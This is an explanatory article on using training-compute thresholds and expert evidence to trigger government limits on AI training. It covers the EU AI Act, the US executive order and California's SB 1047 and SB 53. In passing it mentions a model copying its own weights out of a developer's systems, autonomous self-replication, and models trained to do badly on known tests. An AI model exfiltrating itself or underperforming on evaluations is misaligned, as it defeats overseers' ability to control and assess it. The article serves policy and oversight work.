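# Evidence and expert consensus as triggers for government limits on AI training compute

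## Training compute and the steps from monitoring to restriction

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and since 2023 governments have used it to identify models that may be dangerous enough to deserve attention. Most of the resulting rules are monitoring rules, which require developers to report a large training run, test the model or disclose the results, but do not stop anyone from training it. A smaller group of measures and proposals would forbid, limit or require permission for a training run before it starts. These pre-development restrictions apply to models that nobody has yet built or examined. People still disagree about what evidence, or what degree of agreement among experts, would justify such restrictions. The dispute mostly concerns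 frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

### How training works and how to count it

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The model acquires its general abilities over trillions of tokens. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on worked examples.

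Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. FLOP refers to the total number of operations, while FLOP/s refers to the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week.

For most language models a short formula gives the total. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, build it up from a single token. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards, to find how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Each token therefore costs six operations per parameter, and the whole run costs

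C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a modest run by recent standards. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and the largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The example would also fall below the two best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order of 2023.

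The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models include calculations for NVIDIA's H100 chip, using a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assuming the chip achieves half of it. On those figures, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about two weeks. The largest known data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* rates as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could finish it in a little over two hours if the run used the whole site and lost no efficiency.

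Both methods are approximate. Erben and colleagues compared them across 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Errors of this size matter mainly for models just below a threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than calculating the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% more compute and developers repeat it many times. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, though the European Commission lets providers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the compute that trained a "parent" model from which the new one learns. The choice has become more important. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for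 its R1 model on post-training, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### Why governments look to compute

Developers build models from data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these inputs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and rated compute the easiest to govern. A government can detect it because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy cooling and power lines. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. A government can also deny access to compute, because whoever holds a chip can refuse others its use, whereas anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a published method can copy it for almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in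 the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also easy to measure, because chips can be counted and their speeds are published.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which gives governments a small number of places to intervene. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to produce them, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory.

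Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones may escape detection. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are computing. A regulator needs the owner's records for that.

For a restriction before training, the most important property of compute is that a developer can estimate it while the model is still a plan. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain when the developer plans its infrastructure, 3 to 12 months before training. It improves with small-scale experiments 2 to 6 weeks ahead, and confidence is high by the time the developer commits the hardware, at most two weeks before the start. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often discover what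 a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A restriction before training must therefore rest on indirect evidence of the model's abilities. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that caps compute, presents limits on a trained system's capabilities as preferable.

Heim and Koessler describe an indirect link between compute and risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, though still the best available for an initial assessment.

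Compute is also a shifting proxy for ability, because a given ability takes less compute to reach as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years at the low end of that range, or about seven months at the high end. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed legal threshold would therefore cover more and more of the largest models but miss smaller ones with the abilities its drafters had in mind.

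### From reporting to a ban

Government measures run in a rough order, from those that only inform the authorities to those that prohibit.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Large training runs that the government does not know about | Training, release and use |
| Mandatory testing | Release without a test | Training, and release whatever the result |
| Power to block release | Release of a model that the regulator judges unsafe | Training, and often the developer's own use of the model |
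| Licence to train | Runs above a threshold without prior permission | Approved runs, and all runs below the threshold |
| Compute cap | Any run above a fixed amount, or any use beyond a fixed share of a company's compute | Training under the cap, and use of existing models |
| Ban | All development of a defined kind of AI | AI outside the definition |

Reporting rules, testing requirements and a power to block release all allow the developer to train the model. Licensing is the first step that can restrict training before it starts. The regulator judges each training run under a licensing system, while a cap applies the same limit to every developer.

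Belfield sketches how a government might move from monitoring training runs to restricting them. It could start by requiring advance notice of a planned run, then require a risk assessment, and then require a regulator's approval, as is already the case for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) divides approval into separate decisions on training a model, releasing its weights (the file of parameters, which others can copy) and offering access to it over the internet. A government could block one of these and allow the others.

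The stricter measures usually depend on the milder ones. A cap is hard to enforce unless someone can measure the compute used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Rules on training also leave out inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no compute-threshold regime that imposes a duty on inference, although letting a model compute for longer on each problem can improve its abilities without further training.

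The argument for limiting training, and not only release, is that a government that waits until release to act has already lost much of its control. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraint, stresses that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models fit in about one terabyte, and a state might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

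Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to identify models for regulators to examine, then let tests and risk assessments decide which safety measures each model needs. They accept a few precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them later. Generally, they think cruder evidence should lead to requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Sastry and colleagues, who warn that compute controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, would limit them to risks that justify control in advance. Much of the difficulty is that Barnett's point about copies and Heim and Koessler's point about crude evidence can both be true, because restriction then works best when the least is known.

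### Evidence, triggers and errors

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that brings a specified government measure into force once it is met. The simplest example is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists capability thresholds, under which a developer would have to halt development or add security if a model showed a measurable ability such as autonomous self-replication. Both kinds set a sharp cutoff on something that varies by degree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this as a compromise between the danger a government cares about and what it can measure.

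Five kinds of evidence could support a move to a stricter measure. The amount of compute is available earliest and is the easiest to check, but it is the least direct evidence of danger. Capability evaluations, which test whether a trained model can do a specified dangerous or important task, give more direct evidence, but someone must train a model first. To use them before a run, a government has to take results from an earlier or partly trained model and judge how much the larger run would raise them. A poor score can also mislead, because fine-tuning may bring out abilities that the test missed.

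Incidents are events in which a model has caused harm or come close to it. For example, the European Commission treats a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems as a serious incident that providers must report. Incidents are harder to dismiss as speculation than forecasts, but they come late, and a single one may reveal more about one company's safeguards than about the next generation of models. Expert judgement, from statements, surveys or panels, can address harms that have never occurred. Its weight depends on who the experts are, how much they agree and whether they are answering the question the government faces. Estimated risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide than compute but much harder to measure, and any estimate has to draw on the other kinds of evidence.

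A trigger can restrict training when there is no real danger (a false alarm) or fail to restrict it when there is (a missed alarm). Lowering a compute threshold makes missed alarms rarer and false alarms more common. A false alarm delays or prevents a useful model, which hurts its developer and the people who would have used it. A missed alarm may leave a dangerous model in existence with no reliable way to withdraw it. How likely a harm must be to justify restriction depends on how large one judges each of these losses to be.

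The burden of proof determines whether the government must show that a training run is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. Belfield's pre-approval puts the burden on the developer, who would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The run would not start unless the regulator was convinced. If the burden were on the government, inconclusive evidence would let the run go ahead. Neither side can test a model before it is trained, so when indirect evidence is limited, who bears the burden may alone decide whether the run proceeds.

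## Compute thresholds in the US executive order and the EU AI Act

The United States and the European Union were the first to write training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models into binding rules. The US order took effect in October 2023 and the EU's AI Act in August 2024. Both impose duties on developers of very large models, but neither requires developers to get permission before training one.

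### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. A company developing a model above that threshold, or planning to, had to notify the government. According to Heim and Koessler, the company also had to report how it protected the model's weights from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order did not require companies to do red-teaming or adopt protections. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies towards both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

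A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so most would have fallen below the main threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for these models, because researchers know less about how ability grows with compute in biology, data quality matters more, and many more developers can afford a run of that size. As of July 2024, outside researchers estimated that one model had crossed the biological threshold, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations.

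The order also required companies to report clusters that had fast internal networking and could exceed 10^20 operations per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. At that theoretical peak speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. US cloud companies had to identify foreign customers who used their machines to train highly capable models.

The notification requirement covered planned training, so the government could have learned of a run before it started, but the order gave it no power to stop one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made much use of its mandate to update the thresholds. California's SB 53 still uses the 10^26 figure.

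### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

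Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), according to which developers should know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give first notice when they commit their hardware, then submit fuller reports when training ends and again when the model is final.

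The developer can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In its guidelines, the Commission expects this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Erben and colleagues note that the argument is hard to make before training, when there is no model to test, and suggest that developers could compare the planned model with existing ones.

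The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the burden is then on the Commission, rather than the developer, to make the case, using criteria such as the quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's reach among businesses. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do through a delegated act, without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal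 note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act in July, left the threshold at 10^25.

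### Which EU powers go beyond monitoring

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted two weeks earlier, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including access to the weights. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

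Independent experts advise the Commission through the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can issue an alert by a simple majority of its members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules.

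The EU AI Act is a rare case of a law that specifies how much expert agreement counts. It requires little agreement among the experts on its panel and little evidence, since they need only a reasoned suspicion. The consequences are correspondingly mild. Recital 163 mentions follow-ups such as investigations, but the Commission may decline to use its powers, and the panel cannot restrict a model itself, even by a majority.

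Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. And it can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the text sets no such evidential condition for recall, so a developer facing a recall would probably dispute what "necessary and appropriate" requires.

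The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them only if it finds prima facie (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act, so evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough by itself.

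None of these articles gives the Commission the power to stop a training run. Market restrictions, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability, and the Commission can evaluate a model only once it exists. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this as excluding both pre-training and the later techniques that improve a base model. It argues that the Act may begin to apply when a company deploys a system internally, before any public release.

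This exclusion is in some tension with the duty to notify, which can arise while a model is still in training. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes wider doubts about how far the Act matters during development. Even on a broad reading, early notice only informs the Commission. The Act's main effect on training is likely to be indirect, because a developer that expects to lose the EU market may not think a run is worth its cost.

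Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes such a remark about specific incidents as new for Brussels. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

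### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The two thresholds reflect different views of which models deserved attention. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The US threshold was above that range, so it would apply only to the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen. The EU threshold was at the bottom of the range and covered models already in use, including GPT-4. The Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describe the EU threshold's aim as singling out the most advanced models.

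Cost is another reason to set thresholds high. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing time for a training run cost about $7 million to rent at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Only well-funded companies could afford to exceed either threshold, so the rules would mostly spare start-ups and universities.

None of this shows that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that neither threshold had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues respond to each of her objections and largely accept this one. They argue that a threshold can have a clear purpose without marking a natural boundary, and they propose using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for examination.

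### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler's view is that compute should prompt scrutiny but not decide the remedy, because a threshold can pick out a harmless model. That model would undergo an unnecessary evaluation if the threshold only prompted scrutiny, but it could be blocked altogether if the threshold also decided the remedy. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment.

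Capability evaluations and "effective compute" have both been considered as better measures of risk than training compute. Capability evaluations measure dangerous abilities more directly but are harder to verify, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. Its value depends on the performance measure chosen, and nobody can calculate it reliably until the model exists. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

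Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, argues that without a compute threshold as a filter, regulators looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which small companies could least afford. This is a good argument for a threshold that triggers testing, but not for one that forbids training, because a model that is never trained cannot be tested and cleared.

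Heim and Koessler would require the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are, a stronger requirement based on compute alone. It would affect only a handful of rich companies and would be much less restrictive than banning a training run.

### Algorithmic efficiency and the drifting threshold

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every h months, a run that needs C₀ today will need C₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The slowest of the recent estimates that Barnett cites, a threefold reduction each year, gives a halving time of about 7.6 months. For an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement after two years is

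10^26 × 2^(−24/7.6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A rule set at 10^26 would by then miss new models with that ability by a wide margin, and the EU's threshold would miss them within another two months. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the US order's threshold for biological models. With estimates this far apart, no schedule for lowering a threshold could be relied on to keep pace. Erben and colleagues add that experiments to measure efficiency at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive.

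Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from that level, it will reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in two years, more than a thousand times the EU's threshold.

The threshold therefore has to rise if it is meant to follow the most advanced models, but fall if it is meant to follow a fixed ability. It could perhaps fall more slowly than algorithms improve, because society may learn to defend itself against that ability. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to follow the most advanced models and recommend 10^26 for the EU, partly because the number of models above 10^25 could far exceed what a small office can evaluate. Their forecasts of that number for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

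A threshold could also move automatically, for example by being set at a tenth of the largest known run. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers would find a moving threshold harder to plan around, and a leading company could shift it by choosing when to disclose a large run. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and suggest reviews twice a year. Since frontier compute roughly doubles every six months, each review would have to allow for that growth in advance.

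The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate models below its compute threshold, so the law can cover smaller models that become dangerous as algorithms improve. This is reasonable for a monitoring law, since the Commission can examine a small model once it exists, but it would not help a government that wanted to prevent a particular ability from being built. A compute cap with that aim would have to fall over time, and the caps in treaty drafts start far below both the US and EU thresholds.

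### Compute spent after pre-training

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that post-training and longer inference have weakened the link between pre-training compute and ability. They would count any computation that feeds back into the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. They would exclude computation at the time of use, arguing that it is mostly up to whoever runs the model, not its developer.

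Heim and Koessler leave post-training compute out of the count but would set the threshold to allow for later improvements, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin. They expect these improvements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so the ranking of models by pre-training compute would change little. If they are right, regulators can still use a threshold to identify the most capable models, even when they can infer little from it about what those models can do.

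Erben and colleagues write that this defence would fail if developers stopped making larger base models and instead improved existing ones with little extra compute, so that ability rose while total compute barely changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this and noted that training runs were still growing. They concede that such a shift would make compute thresholds useless as a preventive tool, and lowering the threshold would not help, because the rule would then cover many ordinary models too.

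### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text. This takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts both amounts but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold.

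Erben and colleagues would count only computation tied to the particular model in training, which leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. A finished teacher can be used to train many students, and counting its whole training run each time would place very modest models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers may try to design around any accounting rule. For example, they would count only the largest model when a developer merges several trained models into one, and they admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

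In the EU, designation can again catch a capable student model. The US order had no equivalent for a general-purpose model below 10^26 operations.

### Self-reported figures

Because regulators rely on developers' own figures, Erben and colleagues propose that each developer report two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware used and one based on the model's size and training data. The two can differ by a factor of two in an honest report, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would suggest a false one. A regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used. It could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, although an efficient algorithm or training on a stronger model's outputs would produce the same pattern.

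A developer that falsified its figures consistently would pass the first of these checks, because it supplies both estimates. Cloud companies hold better evidence in their billing and performance records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. The EU also faces a legal obstacle because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so it would need either cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad. A developer could also split a training run between several providers, or own the data centre itself.

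Getting information from whistleblowers takes fewer resources. Erben and colleagues recommended protected channels for them, and the Commission has since opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

According to Transformer's article, large-scale cheating is unlikely because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would take a great risk by lying to a government that might well find out. This is plausible while an honest report leads only to some paperwork and a round of tests. If companies were barred from training models above the threshold, they would have much more to gain from reporting a false figure, and the restriction would need better verification than either the US order or the AI Act has required.

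## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to meet certain conditions before starting a large training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because he thought it was not based on evidence. In 2025 he signed a disclosure law, SB 53. Researchers on both sides of the dispute wrote down how much evidence they thought a government needs before regulating AI development. Their arguments also apply to measures much stricter than those California considered.

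### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. By that estimate, the cost threshold would have determined which models were covered, and it would have exempted larger and larger training runs as computing became cheaper. The bill also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027.

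Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly, including during training. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and when it would shut the model down.

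Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

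SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a covered model once it existed, and barred them from releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to do so, and be able to cut the customer off.

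The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or other permission to train a model. It referred to a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That duty might have obliged a developer to abandon a run that it expected to produce such a model, though the developer would have made that judgement itself. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, presumably including an order to stop a run that had started without the required safeguards. The state would have carried most of the burden of proof in such a case. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million run.

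The bill also allowed its scope to change with the evidence. When resetting the threshold, the agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have had to approve the change.

### The governor's reasons

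In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

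The objection about small models, taken alone, supports a broader law because it concerns dangerous models the bill would miss, while the objection about basic functions supports a narrower law because it concerns harmless uses the bill would regulate. Newsom's preferred criterion, the setting in which a system operates, would also be hard to apply to a training run, because a general-purpose model has no single setting and its developer may not know most of its uses in advance.

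Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, so he would presumably have accepted some evidence short of a disaster, but he did not specify what kind. Several of California's members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, had urged a veto in a letter arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener responded in an interview with the public broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms listed in the bill, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that large models could make this easier. His argument does not establish how much easier.

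### The California Report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

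The report accepts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison is limited, because that prediction rests on well-understood physics, and the report itself describes the science of AI evaluation as immature.

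The report also found that the evidence had grown in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Experts still disagreed widely about the less established risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some thought these risks were decades away, while others thought harm on a societal scale could come within months. The report therefore recommended policies that would generate evidence, including disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. It supported this recommendation with the examples of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents recorded climate risks.

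The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Wiener, cites the report in its findings. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally.

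| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in effect since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No condition on starting a run |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
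| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which included dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and lowering the maximum fine from $10 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch". Anthropic supported the bill, but in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond disclosure and called for binding tests.

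SB 53 could restrict a large developer through the developer's own framework, which the law requires it to follow. If a developer promises in its framework to halt work when a model reaches some dangerous ability, breaking that promise is a violation. But the developer can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

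Legislators chose disclosure even though they recognized that the possible harm was large. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a committee hearing in May 2025, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially catastrophic or even existential. Any standard of evidence is hardest to apply to risks like these, which combine a low probability with a very large loss.

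### Strong evidence before strong policy

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and fifteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement prompted partly by the fight over SB 1047. It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The signatories included Li, and the first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California Report.

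They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Like Hooker, they saw no solid evidence behind the US and EU compute thresholds. But they expected much more powerful and risky models soon, and called for an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with monitoring of real-world misuse.

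Their most useful proposal for designing triggers is a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if it occurs. But the statement left the blueprint for later work, and it did not define "highly committal" or the standard that evidence would have to meet. A reader could apply the term to a training ban or to SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

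### Rules that produce evidence

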